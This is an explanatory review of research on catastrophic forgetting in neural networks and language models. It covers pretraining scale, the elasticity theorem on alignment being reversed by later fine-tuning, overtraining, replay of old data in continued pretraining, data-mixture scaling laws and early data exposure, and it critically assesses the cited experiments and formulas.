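Graldi and colleagues trained image classifiers on a series of tasks in two setups, one where extra width makes training lazier, meaning that the network's features change less, and one where it doesn't. Extra width reduced forgetting only in the first setup. They then set γ to γ₀√N, where N is the width, and varied γ₀ from nearly 0, which is lazy, to 1. Forgetting stayed low until γ₀ reached a threshold and then rose sharply, and above the threshold extra width didn't help. Overall accuracy was highest at a γ₀ of about 0.1, where the networks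 still learned new tasks well without forgetting much.

Pretraining can make later training lazier, meaning that the network's features change less. This happened when the first task included many kinds of object, because the features learned from it were also useful for the later tasks. Extra width then consistently reduced forgetting. This may explain why Ramasesh and colleagues found that larger size helped pretrained networks but not networks trained from scratch.

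It's unclear how far these results apply to language models, which are much larger. Graldi and colleagues found that longer training and higher learning rates change the features more. If language models behave the same way, size would protect them better during a short fine-tuning run than during a very long one.

Even a large pretrained model may forget much of what it learned unless later training includes some old data. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) trained robot-control models on a series of tasks. With 2% of the earlier tasks' data mixed in, success rates on those tasks fell by about 10 to 20 percentage points in the pretrained models and 40 to 50 in smaller models trained from scratch. Without old data, two pretrained models lost 70 and 75 points on one set of tasks.

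### The elasticity theorem

The effects of pretraining might be harder to remove than those of fine-tuning because pretraining usually involves far more data. Ji, Wang and colleagues develop this idea into a theorem in *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024). They call a model elastic if, after alignment (the training meant to make it safe or helpful), a little further training can return it to its earlier behavior.

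Their argument treats a language model as a program for compressing text. A model that gives the right tokens high probabilities can encode a text in fewer bits, so a lower loss means a shorter code. The theorem covers three datasets:

- D₁ is a large dataset, such as the pretraining corpus.
- D₂ is a much smaller one, such as the alignment data.
- D₃ is a still smaller one that disturbs the model.

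Let k be the size of D₁ divided by the size of D₂, and let l be the size of D₃ divided by the size of D₂. As l grows, the theorem states that

rate of change for D₂ = Θ(k × rate of change for D₁)

The rates measure how well the model compresses each dataset, and Θ means the two sides are equal up to a constant factor. The change for each dataset is therefore inversely proportional to its size. If pretraining used a trillion tokens and alignment a billion, k is 1,000, so the fit to the alignment data changes 1,000 times as much as the fit to the pretraining data, up to that constant factor.

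The result depends on several assumptions:

- The model compresses all three datasets together.
- It captures the probabilities of token sequences perfectly up to a certain length, which increases with model size.
- The datasets are independent, and the probabilities of their possible responses follow Pareto distributions with the same parameters. In a Pareto distribution, a few values are much larger than the rest.
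- D₁ is far larger than D₂, and D₂ is far larger than D₃.

Under these assumptions, the combined data give each response the probability

(k × p₁ + p₂ + l × p₃) / (k + 1 + l)

where p₁, p₂ and p₃ are its probabilities in the three datasets. Ji and colleagues calculate how the average code length for each dataset changes as l grows. For large k, the change is proportional to 1/k for D₂ and 1/k² for D₁, which gives the ratio of k.

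The direction of the changes is less certain than their ratio. Ji and colleagues find that the normalized compression rate rises for both datasets and interpret this as a worse fit. But they define the rate as a constant minus the code length, so a rise would mean a better fit. Their approximation for D₁ also drops a term about as large as the one it keeps. With that term included, adding D₃ makes the model fit D₁ slightly worse and D₂ better, and the change for D₂ is still about k times as large. This can happen because D₁ dominates the mixture, and adding unrelated data spreads the probabilities out a little. The theorem therefore supports the ratio, but the claim that the model loses its alignment depends on the experiments.

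### Experiments on elasticity

Ji and colleagues first tested whether it is easier to move a model back toward an earlier state than forward. They fine-tuned three Llama models, with 7, 8 and 13 billion weights, on each of three datasets and saved a checkpoint after each third of the data. They then trained earlier checkpoints on responses from later ones, and vice versa. The training loss was lower going backward in all 27 comparisons. For Llama 2 7B on a set of general instructions, the loss was 0.159 when the second checkpoint was trained on the first's responses and 0.202 in the other direction.

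Some of the differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 compared with 0.1721. A lower loss also doesn't necessarily mean the model had less to change, because the earlier checkpoint's responses may have been more predictable.

The second experiment tests more directly whether alignment lasts. Ji and colleagues fine-tuned models on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews or safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 negative reviews or unsafe answers. Models trained on more positive or safe examples started with higher scores, but their scores fell faster and ended lower than those of models trained on fewer. The decline then slowed, which Ji and colleagues attribute to the models being close to their pretrained behavior. The effect also appeared in a film review test that reversed the order, with negative reviews first.

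They repeated the experiment with Qwen models of 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters and with checkpoints of TinyLlama, a small open model, from 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens of pretraining. In larger models and later checkpoints, the scores fell faster at first and more slowly afterwards. This suggests that larger size and longer pretraining can help pretrained behavior return after alignment. However, the second round of training taught the models the opposite of the first, so the experiment doesn't show how quickly they would lose their alignment while learning something unrelated, such as mathematics.

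### Catastrophic overtraining

Longer pretraining can also make pretrained abilities easier to lose. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, compared checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion weights. Its benchmark scores improved throughout pretraining. But after fine-tuning on conversations, the checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on an instruction-following test and about 2% lower on science questions than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. Overall, it was no better than a fine-tuned checkpoint pretrained on 1.5 trillion tokens.

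Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining. It appeared in OLMo-1B after about 2.5 trillion tokens of pretraining, but they didn't find it in 7-billion-weight OLMo models pretrained on up to 3 trillion. This could mean that larger models are less vulnerable, or only that the problem starts later in them. If it depends on the number of tokens per weight, a 7-billion-weight model would need about 17.5 trillion tokens to reach the same point.

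The OLMo-1B checkpoints all came from one pretraining run, so they differed in learning rate as well as in number of tokens. To remove this difference, Springer and colleagues pretrained models with 15 to 90 million weights on 4 to 128 billion tokens, lowering the learning rate to zero at the end of every run. They then added random noise of a fixed size to the weights. The longer a model's pretraining, the more its perplexity rose. At first, the improvement from extra pretraining outweighed this larger rise, but eventually models with longer pretraining had higher perplexity after the noise was added.

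Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate gave the same pattern. Choosing the best learning rate for each new task helped in some cases, but for four of the six tasks, very long pretraining still led to worse perplexity on the pretraining text after fine-tuning. A lower learning rate could delay this, but the models then learned less of the new task.

The researchers also show how this can happen in a simple linear network with two layers. The network learns patterns in order of strength. Learning a pattern of strength σ reduces the pretraining loss by σ², but also gives noise another way to do damage. The loss after adding noise changes by at least

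2dγ²σ − σ²

where d is the number of inputs and γ is here the size of the noise. With 100 inputs and noise of 0.05, the expression becomes 0.5σ − σ². A strong pattern with σ = 1 removes 1 from the loss and adds about 0.5 in sensitivity, so it's worth learning. A weak pattern with σ = 0.2 removes only 0.04 and adds about 0.10. Longer pretraining eventually reaches these weaker patterns. A similar result holds for fine-tuning if the new task is different enough and nothing limits how far the network moves.

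Longer pretraining doesn't always increase forgetting. Ramasesh and colleagues found that their image classifiers forgot less as pretraining continued, with no sign of a reversal. But they measured how well the classifiers kept a task learned after pretraining, while Springer and colleagues measured the loss of pretrained abilities.

### Do the two results conflict?

The elasticity theorem seems to contradict the overtraining results. According to the theorem, the larger the pretraining dataset, the less a given amount of later data changes the model's fit to the pretraining data. But in experiments by Springer and colleagues, the same later training did more damage to models that had been pretrained for longer.

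The main difference is that the theorem assumes the model compresses all the data together, as if it were retrained on the complete mixture, including the pretraining text, whenever new data arrived. Springer and colleagues studied ordinary fine-tuning, which leaves the old text out, so their results are a better guide to what happens without replay.

The two studies also compare different things. Ji and colleagues compare how quickly one model loses two things it has learned, while Springer and colleagues compare how much of one thing models lose after different amounts of pretraining. Suppose a fine-tuning run raises a model's pretraining loss by 0.01 nats and its loss on alignment data by 0.5 nats. If the model had been pretrained for longer, the same run might raise them by 0.03 and 0.9 nats. The model would be more fragile, but it would still lose its alignment much faster than its general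 knowledge.

Greater fragility might explain part of the TinyLlama result, since a model that is more sensitive to any change would also lose its alignment faster. To separate the two explanations, researchers could pretrain models for different lengths of time, give them all the same later training, and track both pretraining loss and aligned behavior as that training proceeds.

The theorem also applies only when the later dataset is far smaller than the alignment dataset, so it doesn't predict what would be overwritten if later training approached the size of pretraining.

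### When a model runs out of room

Limited capacity may be another reason longer pretraining increases forgetting. Marek and colleagues cite estimates that a language model can store about 2 to 4 bits per weight. By those estimates, a model with 6 million weights could hold at most 3 megabytes. They pretrained one such model on 100 billion tokens, or about 17,000 tokens per weight, and another on 20 tokens per weight.

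They then trained both models on Spanish, with a penalty for changing their predictions on the kind of text they already knew. The model with less pretraining improved its Spanish without getting worse at English. With a strong penalty, the model with more pretraining kept its English but couldn't learn as much Spanish. With a weak one, it learned Spanish but forgot a lot of English.

This suggests that a small model can run out of capacity, so that learning something new requires overwriting something old. Larger models should reach that point later. But capacity can't be the only explanation, because models of the same size that predict their pretraining text equally well can forget very different amounts.

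### Making pretrained models less fragile

Sharpness-aware minimization, the pretraining method that Watts and colleagues used to reduce forgetting, updates the model with gradients measured at slightly worse weights nearby.

The tested models had 20, 60 and 150 million weights and were pretrained on 4 to 192 billion tokens. The largest highlighted reduction was 80%, in the 60-million-weight model fine-tuned on code after 192 billion tokens of pretraining. The benefit was smallest for general instructions, probably because these were more like the pretraining text.

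The advantage of sharpness-aware pretraining over the standard AdamW optimizer grew with longer pretraining. As AdamW models improved, they often reached a point where further pretraining made them forget more during fine-tuning. The sharpness-aware models didn't reach that point in these experiments. They also forgot less than AdamW models with the same pretraining loss, so being at an earlier stage of training doesn't explain the difference.

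Curvature measurements suggest that the method works by making the loss flatter. Curvature in the direction that fine-tuning moved the weights rose with longer pretraining, but more slowly in the sharpness-aware models. However, the distance-and-curvature formula usually overestimated the damage, and it became less accurate as pretraining got longer.

Sharpness-aware minimization roughly doubles the computing needed for each step. Using a higher learning rate during pretraining also reduced forgetting, and so did shortening the final period over which the rate is lowered. Lowering the rate over the last 20% of pretraining gave the best model before later training, but lowering it over the last 5%, the shortest period tested, gave the best balance between learning and forgetting. Marek and colleagues also found less forgetting after pretraining at a high learning rate, even when they compared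 models with the same English loss.

To test a larger model with less compute, Watts and colleagues took OLMo-2-1B after 4 trillion tokens of pretraining and trained it with the sharpness-aware method for another 50 billion, about 1% as many. They gave a second copy the same extra training with the usual optimizer. Before fine-tuning, the sharpness-aware model scored slightly lower on a set of benchmarks, 42.9 compared with 43.2. But its score fell 31% less than the second copy's after fine-tuning on one set of mathematics problems, 22% less after another and 35% less after general instructions. Rounding its weights to 4 bits also did 40% less damage. The method didn't reduce forgetting when they fine-tuned the model on music data, and they don't yet know why it helps with some kinds of data and not others.

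## Continued-pretraining runs as large as the original, and the effect of mixing in old data

Some continued-pretraining runs have used about as many tokens as the original pretraining, and a few have used more. In the best-documented runs, models kept most of their earlier abilities when some of the training text came from the original corpus, and lost much more when none did. It is less clear whether the old text prevents forgetting or restores what the model has forgotten.

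### From the Pile to SlimPajama or German

The clearest experiments of this size come from Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues, in *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models*. They pretrained a model with 405 million weights on 300 billion tokens of the Pile, which is mostly English. They then trained it on either 300 billion tokens of SlimPajama, which overlaps with the Pile, or 200 billion tokens of German web pages, so the ratio of later to original tokens was 1 or 0.67. The learning rate rose again to its pretraining peak of 0.0003 and then fell to a tenth of that, as it had the first time.

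In some runs, the researchers replaced a fixed share of the new text with text from the Pile. With 5% replay, the model trained on 285 billion tokens of SlimPajama and 15 billion of the Pile, so replay didn't make the run longer. For comparison, they trained models from scratch on the Pile and the new text together, using 600 billion tokens when the new text was SlimPajama and 500 billion when it was German. The original model's loss on the Pile was 2.17 nats.

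| Share of old text | Pile loss after SlimPajama | SlimPajama loss | Pile loss after German | German loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.44 | 2.50 | 3.56 | 1.11 |
| 1% | 2.26 | 2.50 | 2.83 | 1.12 |
| 5% | 2.23 | 2.51 | 2.57 | 1.12 |
| 10% | 2.21 | 2.51 | 2.46 | 1.13 |
| 25% | not tested | not tested | 2.33 | 1.16 |
| 50% | 2.16 | 2.54 | 2.24 | 1.22 |
| Both corpora from scratch | 2.17 | 2.53 | 2.26 | 1.25 |

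Without replay, the loss on the Pile rose by 0.27 nats after training on SlimPajama, a 31% increase in perplexity, and by 1.39 nats after training on German, which quadrupled perplexity. Replacing 1% of the new text with old data removed two-thirds of the rise for SlimPajama and about half for German. More replay helped further, but with diminishing returns. In the German runs, going from 1% to 10% replay lowered the Pile loss by another 0.37 nats, and going from 10% to 50% lowered it by 0.22.

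Small amounts of replay barely reduce new learning. With 10% replay, the loss on German was only 0.02 nats higher than with none. With 50%, it was 0.11 nats higher, because the model had read only half as much German.

The models with 50% replay did about as well as those trained from scratch on both corpora. In the German case, they did slightly better on both languages, despite training on 100 billion fewer German tokens. With 25% replay, the average of the two losses was 1.75, the same as for training from scratch on both. A developer who already had the pretrained model could reach that average by training on 200 billion more tokens instead of starting again with 500 billion.

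The model trained on the Pile and German together had a Pile loss of 2.26, 0.09 nats higher than the model trained on the Pile alone. A model this small may not have the capacity to learn both languages as well as it could learn one. With 25% replay, the Pile loss ended 0.16 nats above its starting point, and more than half of that rise may come from learning both languages in one small model.

Benchmark results were similar. The original model averaged 34.0% on a set of English tests. After further training on German, the average fell to 29.2% without replay but only to 32.5% with 25% replay, almost the same as for joint training. After further training on SlimPajama, it rose slightly with or without replay, though the researchers suspect that differences this small are noise.

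In a repeat of the SlimPajama experiment with a model of about 10 billion weights, Pile loss rose by 0.23 nats without replay and 0.04 with 5% replay, compared with 0.27 and 0.06 for the smaller model. The larger model therefore forgot slightly less, but replay reduced forgetting much more than the increase in size did.

A low learning rate also limited forgetting. When the rate stayed at 0.00003, its value at the end of pretraining, Pile loss rose the least with both new corpora. But the model learned less German than with any other schedule.

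### How much survives without old text

Training on 300 billion tokens of SlimPajama raised the model's Pile loss from 2.17 to 2.44. This small increase is weak evidence of retention, because a model can learn most of what it needs to predict the Pile from SlimPajama. Ibrahim and colleagues trained another 405-million-weight model on SlimPajama alone, and its Pile loss was 2.51, only 0.07 nats worse than that of the model first trained on 300 billion tokens of the Pile.

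A fairer measure of retention compares the pretrained model with one that never saw the old corpus:

share of advantage kept = (loss without the Pile − loss after later training) / (loss without the Pile − original loss)

For the smaller model and SlimPajama, this is (2.51 − 2.44) / (2.51 − 2.17), or about 21%. The same calculation for the other runs without replay gives:

| Later training | Loss on the Pile if trained only on the new corpus | Loss after the Pile, then the new corpus | Original loss | Advantage kept |
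|---|---|---|---|---|
| SlimPajama, 405 million weights | 2.51 | 2.44 | 2.17 | 21% |
| SlimPajama, 10 billion weights | 2.08 | 1.98 | 1.75 | 30% |
| German, 405 million weights | 3.97 | 3.56 | 2.17 | 23% |

The English benchmarks also suggest that the German run kept 24% of the advantage from training on the Pile, since the model trained only on German averaged 27.7%. So at token ratios between 0.67 and 1, these models lost 70% to 79% of that advantage. The German run caused about five times as much forgetting in nats as the SlimPajama run with the smaller model, but the share of the advantage lost was almost the same.

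Even these figures may overstate what the models retained. The models trained on two corpora had more training overall and were also slightly better on the new text, so part of their advantage on the Pile could come from being better at predicting text in general. The figures could also understate retention, because knowledge that the German run had suppressed might have returned after a little retraining on English. Ibrahim and colleagues didn't test this.

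They also found that the order of the text matters within a single corpus. Training on SlimPajama one source at a time gave such poor results that they recommend mixing the sources whenever possible.

### Larger runs by developers

Published accounts of much larger runs give fewer details. In *DeepSeek-Coder-V2*, Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2024) took a checkpoint of DeepSeek-V2, a general model, after 4.2 trillion tokens of training and trained it on another 6 trillion, 1.43 times as many as before. The later text was 60% source code, 10% mathematics and 30% ordinary language from DeepSeek-V2's training corpus.

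The later run therefore included 1.8 trillion tokens of old material, equal in size to 43% of the model's earlier training data. It also repeated the new code about three times, because the code corpus contained only 1.17 trillion tokens.

Zhu and colleagues report large gains in coding and mathematics, with general language performance comparable to DeepSeek-V2's. The smaller experiments suggested this would happen, since 30% replay is more than was needed to match the average loss of joint training on English and German. The developers also fine-tuned the model partly on general instruction data from DeepSeek-V2, which further trained its conversational abilities. According to Ibrahim and colleagues, the starting checkpoint also helped because its learning rate hadn't yet decayed, so training could continue smoothly without re-warming.

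An earlier DeepSeek model used much less general text. In *DeepSeek-Coder*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a general model with 7 billion weights on 2 trillion more tokens to produce DeepSeek-Coder-v1.5. (The paper's conclusion gives 2 billion, which appears to be a mistake.) The added text was 70% source code, 24% text about programming or mathematics, and 6% general Chinese and English.

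Guo and colleagues compared DeepSeek-Coder-v1.5 with a code model of about the same size that they had trained from scratch on 2 trillion tokens, 87% of them code. They didn't compare DeepSeek-Coder-v1.5 with the general model they started from, so their scores don't show what it lost. It scored 49.1% on MMLU, against 36.6% for the code model, and 69.9% against 53.8% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. On a set of Python problems the two were almost equal, with 60.4% for DeepSeek-Coder-v1.5 and 60.6% for the code model.

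Much of that extra general ability probably came from the first model's pretraining and survived 2 trillion tokens of mostly code. The comparison isn't perfect, because DeepSeek-Coder-v1.5's later training also included more general and mathematical text than the code model's training did.

Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a more recent case. Cursor, which makes programming software, started with Kimi K2.5, an open model with about a trillion weights. It continued pretraining on a large collection of mostly code, then used reinforcement learning on coding tasks. The score on Cursor's own benchmark rose from 36.0% to 61.3%. This is good evidence that this kind of specialization works, but it provides little evidence about forgetting because the main results cover only coding. The report also omits the token count, learning rate and share of old text for the continued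 pretraining.

The highest ratio of later to original training tokens, 2.5, comes from a study with a different purpose. In *Small LLMs*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) pretrained a model with 8 billion weights on 200 billion tokens, removed about half of the weights and trained what was left on up to 500 billion more tokens. They compared these models with models of the same shape that started from random weights and were trained on the same later text. The pretrained models began far ahead, and their lead shrank during training but remained after 500 billion tokens.

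Both stages used the same web corpus, so the later text did not push the models away from what they had learned. The result shows how long a head start can last under favorable conditions. Removing half the weights also destroyed some of the original learning, so the lead might have been larger without the removal.

The table brings these runs together. A dash means that the developers' account of the run gives no figure.

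| Run | Original tokens | Later tokens | Token ratio | Old or general text | Peak later learning rate | What the model kept or lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pile to SlimPajama, 405 million weights | 300 billion | 300 billion | 1 | 0–50% | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | Pile loss up 0.27 nats without replay, 0.06 with 5% |
| Pile to SlimPajama, 10 billion weights | 300 billion | 300 billion | 1 | 0% or 5% | Same as in pretraining | Pile loss up 0.23 nats without replay, 0.04 with 5% |
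| Pile to German, 405 million weights | 300 billion | 200 billion | 0.67 | 0–50% | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | Pile loss up 1.39 nats without replay, 0.16 with 25% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 4.2 trillion | 6 trillion | 1.43 | 30% | Based on DeepSeek-V2's | General performance comparable to DeepSeek-V2's |
| DeepSeek-Coder-v1.5 | — | 2 trillion | — | 6% | — | Better general scores than a code model trained from scratch |
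| Composer 2 | — | — | — | Mostly code | — | Large gains in coding, no general scores |
| Model with half its weights removed | 200 billion | 10–500 billion | 0.05–2.5 | All from the original corpus | Best of five, from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻³ | A shrinking lead over training from scratch |

Every run with a known ratio of later to original training above 1 included the kind of text used in the original training, so the best evidence on training without it goes only up to a ratio of 1 and a model with 10 billion parameters.

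### Why a little old text helps so much

In the fine-tuning experiments by Béthune and colleagues, 1% replay also prevented much of the forgetting. They point out that replay amounts to adding the old loss to the training objective. If a share p of the text is old, the model minimizes

training loss = (1 − p) × loss on new text + p × loss on old text

With p = 0.01, the new text has 99 times as much weight as the old, yet the old text still has a large effect.

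The two-weight network from the first section, which lost its answer of 1 to (1, 1) when it learned to answer 0 to (1, 0), helps to explain it. If the loss is the squared error, replay changes what the network minimizes to

(1 − p) × a² + p × (a + b − 1)²

This is zero when a = 0 and b = 1, for any p that leaves some old examples in the data. With a smaller p, the network takes longer to reach these values, but it still reaches them. Without replay, nothing pushes b toward 1.

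Replay helps much less when the old and new material conflict. Suppose a single weight w has to be 0 for the old task and 1 for the new one, and a fraction p of the training data is replayed from the old task. The training loss is (1 − p) × (w − 1)² + p × w², which is lowest at w = 1 − p. With 1% replay, the weight settles at 0.99 and the old behavior is almost gone.

Language models are probably somewhere between these two cases. One model can learn both English and German, so mixing in a small amount of English prevents much of the forgetting. But the higher Pile loss after joint training suggests that a small model lacks the capacity to learn both languages as well as it could learn one. A change in behavior that contradicts the old text, such as a new way of answering the same question, might be closer to the second case.

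### Laws for choosing a mixture

Researchers have tried to predict how much old text a run needs. Que, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *D-CPT Law*, trained Qwen1.5 models with 0.5, 1.8 and 4 billion weights on nine mixtures of general text and text from a specialized domain. They did this for six domains: code, mathematics, law, chemistry, music and medicine. Their formula is

loss = E + A / N^α + B × r^η / D^β + C / (r + ε)^γ

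N is the number of weights, and D is the number of tokens in the later run. r is the share of the mixture that comes from the domain whose loss is being predicted, either general text or chemistry. The remaining letters are fitted constants, with different values for the two domains.

The second term shrinks as models get larger, the third as training gets longer, and the fourth as the mixture contains more of the relevant text. The small constant ε keeps the fourth term from becoming infinite when the mixture contains no such text. The formula accounts for more than 97% of the variation in loss, and it predicted the general loss of a 7-billion-weight model that the researchers had left out of the fit.

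In one example, they planned to train the 1.8-billion-weight model on 10 billion tokens of chemistry and general text. Its general loss started at 2.8602 nats, and they allowed it to rise by up to 3%, to 2.946, which is a 9% increase in perplexity. The formula gave 92.4% as the largest share of chemistry text within that limit, leaving 760 million tokens for general text. It predicted a general loss of 2.9458 and a chemistry loss of 1.7284. The measured losses after training were 2.9445 and 1.7291.

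General text can even help a model learn the new domain when little domain text is available. For 5 billion tokens of music, the formula predicted that the loss on music would be lowest if music made up 73.2% of a 6.8-billion-token mixture. That mixture did best of the ten the researchers tried.

Que and colleagues also added a constant for how easily a model learns a domain, estimated from the initial loss and how quickly it first falls. With this constant, applying the law to a new domain takes about 1% of the usual training compute.

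The formula doesn't describe how forgetting builds up during a run. With no general text, r is zero and the third term disappears, so the predicted general loss is the same after a billion later tokens as after a trillion. With any general text, the predicted loss falls as the run gets longer. The formula may be accurate enough for comparing mixtures, but it isn't suitable for forecasting a long run without replay.

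Gu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *CMR Scaling Law*, wanted to find the largest share of new text a model can take without losing its general ability. They pretrained four models on 200 billion tokens of Chinese, English and code, then trained them on 20 billion more that included financial text. General loss usually rose at first and later came down. To track this, they fitted the change in general loss with two power terms:

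change in general loss = a × T^s + b × T^u + c

where T is the amount of later training and the other letters are constants. One term can describe the rise and the other the recovery.

They count a share of financial text as acceptable if it meets two conditions. The general loss must end no more than 0.05 nats above its starting value, and the overall balance between general and financial loss must be improving by the end of the run. In practice, the second condition comes close to requiring that the general loss has passed its peak. The largest acceptable share is the critical mixture ratio, which follows

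critical mixture ratio = α × T^s + β

with its own fitted constants. For 20 billion tokens, they estimated these values:

| Model weights | Largest acceptable share of financial text |
|---|---|
| 460 million | 29.8% |
| 940 million | 34.9% |
| 1.6 billion | 41.4% |
| 3.1 billion | 47.8% |

For academic papers, the smallest model's critical mixture ratio was higher, at 36.7%. About 10% of the pretraining text was already academic papers, so training on more of them was a smaller change from the original data.

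The critical mixture ratio is a share of the text within one run, not the ratio of later training to original training. The token ratio was 0.1 for all four models. A critical mixture ratio of 47.8% means that the 20 billion tokens can include about 9.6 billion tokens of financial text if the other 10.4 billion are general.

The critical mixture ratio rises as the later run gets longer, because the general loss has more time to recover. Gu and colleagues suggest that it could approach 100% if training went on forever. The German runs cast doubt on this for text very different from the old corpus. With 99% German, the Pile loss was still 0.66 nats above its starting value after 200 billion tokens, which is 13 times the rise that Gu and colleagues allow. However, the German runs used a peak learning rate ten times higher than theirs.

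The two laws also lead to very different mixtures for models of similar size. The limit is 92.4% chemistry text for a model of 1.8 billion weights under one law, and 41.4% financial text for a model of 1.6 billion under the other. The models and domains differ, but Que and colleagues also accepted a larger rise in general loss, 0.086 nats instead of 0.05, and didn't require the loss to be falling. The best mixture depends heavily on how large a rise in general loss a developer will accept.

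Neither formula includes the number of pretraining tokens, so neither can show whether a model pretrained on ten times as much data would need less replay.

### Introducing material during pretraining

Developers can also make a skill more durable before any forgetting begins. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) trained models in three stages. In the main experiments, a model with 135 million weights trained first on about 10 billion tokens of web text, then on a target subject, such as music, and finally on 200 million tokens of something else, such as chemistry. The researchers then measured how much knowledge of the target subject the model had retained.

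In some runs, the researchers mixed part of the music text into pretraining, the first stage. They used music datasets of 30, 150 and 300 million tokens and showed each passage at most once during pretraining, so music made up no more than about 3% of it. In the second stage, every model trained on music until it stopped improving.

Including music data in pretraining made almost no difference to the loss on music right after the second stage. But the more of it a model had seen, the less it forgot about music during the chemistry stage. Measuring the loss on music before the chemistry stage would therefore not have shown which models would forget the least.

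Models with early exposure had also seen more music in total, which could explain the result. To rule this out, Feng and colleagues gave every model one pass through the music text and varied how much of it came in the first stage. Moving music earlier made the loss worse after the second stage but better after the third. They conclude that the best division puts some but not all of the music in the first stage. But they also say the final loss fell consistently as more music moved into that stage, so a developer who cared only about retention might put all of it there.

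The benefit appeared in all four sequences tested, which used music, chemistry and general instructions in different orders, and a similar pattern appeared in a model with 1 billion weights. Replaying 1% of the general web text during the second stage added to the benefit, as did dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. In the larger model, replay did less to preserve the target skill but still protected general ability.

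Feng and colleagues explain why timing matters by analyzing the same kind of two-layer linear network that Springer and colleagues analyze. This network learns stronger features first. Some of its features are useful for several subjects, and others only for music. A feature whose strength is zero at the start of the second stage can never grow. A network that saw no music during pretraining therefore has no music-only features and has to learn music by changing the shared ones, which the chemistry stage then changes again. If music appeared early, the network has separate features for it, and training on chemistry doesn't change them.

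A network can learn a feature from a small amount of early text. If a feature has strength β in music and music makes up a share α of pretraining, its effective strength is αβ. Suppose β is 20 and the network learns any feature with an effective strength above 0.1. A 1% share of music gives an effective strength of 0.2, so the network learns the feature.

*Mix Early, Forget Less* reports nearly the same findings, including the extra benefit from replay and dropout, but it appears to describe the same line of work, so it shouldn't count as independent confirmation. The final stage in Feng and colleagues' main experiments was only 2% as long as pretraining. Early exposure might make less difference if the two stages were equally long. They also didn't test reinforcement learning.

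### Memory or rehearsal

A low loss on old text after a run with replay can't show on its own that the model retained any of its earlier learning, because the model may have relearned the same things from the replayed text. In the two-weight example, replay would restore the old answer even if the network had lost it completely.

With 1% replay, the German run included 2 billion tokens of the Pile, compared with 300 billion in pretraining. Ibrahim and colleagues replayed the Pile in its original order, so the model saw only the first part again. Those 2 billion tokens contain plenty of examples of English grammar and common facts, but if a fact appeared only in the other 298 billion, the model would have had to retain it without seeing it again. The average Pile loss would barely change if the model forgot many such facts.

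The experiments don't include a model trained from scratch on 99% German and 1% Pile, which would be a useful control. If that model also reached a Pile loss of 2.83, replay would be enough to explain the result, though this seems unlikely with so little English. Researchers could also leave one subject out of the replayed text and test whether the model still knew it afterwards, similar to Zheng and colleagues' test with invented people.

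Runs without replay give more direct evidence of durable memory. After a full-sized second run, 21% to 30% of the Pile advantage remained, although part of that may come from longer training. The general scores of DeepSeek-Coder-v1.5 are also evidence, since general text made up so little of its later training. The early-exposure experiments give the clearest evidence because the chemistry stage contained no music, but that stage was short.

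Replay may also help a model retain knowledge that the replayed text doesn't contain. *Continual Memorization of Factoids in Language Models* (2024) analyzes the effect of mixing random or generic text into training, either while a model memorizes a set of facts or while it learns a later set. The added text doesn't need to repeat the facts. The derivation treats each stage of training as a single step and ignores smaller terms, so it explains how mixing could reduce forgetting but not by how much. If the effect is large in practice, some of the benefit of 1% replay may come from keeping the weights in a region where the model can still use old knowledge.

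*Beyond Data Schedule* (2026) describes forgetting in continued pretraining as a result of the training regime, not an inevitable result of more training. The runs in this section support that view. After similar amounts of later training, Pile loss rose by up to 1.39 nats in some runs and fell in others, depending on the new corpus and the share of old text.

If a developer can keep adding old text, it may not matter much whether a model remembers or relearns what that text covers, but it matters more for anything the text rarely contains. The 30% of ordinary language in DeepSeek-Coder-V2's later training would have kept training the model on grammar and general knowledge, but much less on obscure facts or unusual behaviors. Good average scores after such a run don't show whether those facts and behaviors survived.

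## How fast facts, skills, formats and values are lost

Models lose facts, skills, formats and values at different rates. The same later training can make a model better at mathematics, worse at questions about films and less likely to refuse a harmful request. The type of knowledge or behavior explains only part of the difference. Whether the new data support or contradict the old behavior seems to matter at least as much, and some apparent losses come from how researchers score answers.

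### What each test measures

A fact is a piece of information, such as who led a country in a given year. Researchers test it by asking the model for it or by measuring the probability the model gives to the right words. A skill is something the model can apply to problems it hasn't seen, such as arithmetic or logical deduction, and researchers measure the share of new problems it solves. A format is the form of an answer, such as a single letter on the last line, and researchers check whether the output follows the instructions. A value here means a tendency to choose one kind of action over another. Researchers count how often a model refuses harmful requests, or describe a dilemma and have it choose between two courses of action.

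One question can test a fact, a skill and a format at once. To get a multiple-choice history question right, a model has to recall the fact, reason to the right option and put its letter where the scoring software reads it. If any of these steps fails, the software marks the answer wrong.

### Facts and skills in widely used models

Harmon and colleagues made the broadest comparison of facts and skills, testing nearly 30 combinations of model and later training. They sorted the nearly 100 subdivisions of 12 public benchmarks into nine categories. The table gives the percentage of all questions in each category whose answers went from right to wrong ("lost") and from wrong to right ("gained"), corrected for guessing. All three models in the table started as versions of Qwen2.5. The last one, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, learned from written-out reasoning.

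| Category | Instruction tuning, 7 billion weights: lost / gained | More pretraining on code, 7 billion: lost / gained | Reasoning training, 32 billion: lost / gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culture | 16.5 / 5.2 | 10.9 / 10.0 | 18.8 / 2.5 |
| Knowledge | 15.0 / 7.5 | 6.0 / 5.4 | 15.3 / 6.8 |
| Liberal arts | 6.6 / 5.7 | 7.0 / 2.2 | 3.6 / 6.1 |
| Science and technology | 5.4 / 11.9 | 5.9 / 2.8 | 2.4 / 13.3 |
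| Common sense | 5.4 / 17.5 | 9.0 / 13.8 | 3.9 / 8.7 |
| Language | 9.2 / 8.3 | 8.4 / 7.6 | 6.9 / 10.2 |
| Logic | 8.4 / 14.6 | 9.5 / 9.7 | 2.3 / 11.7 |
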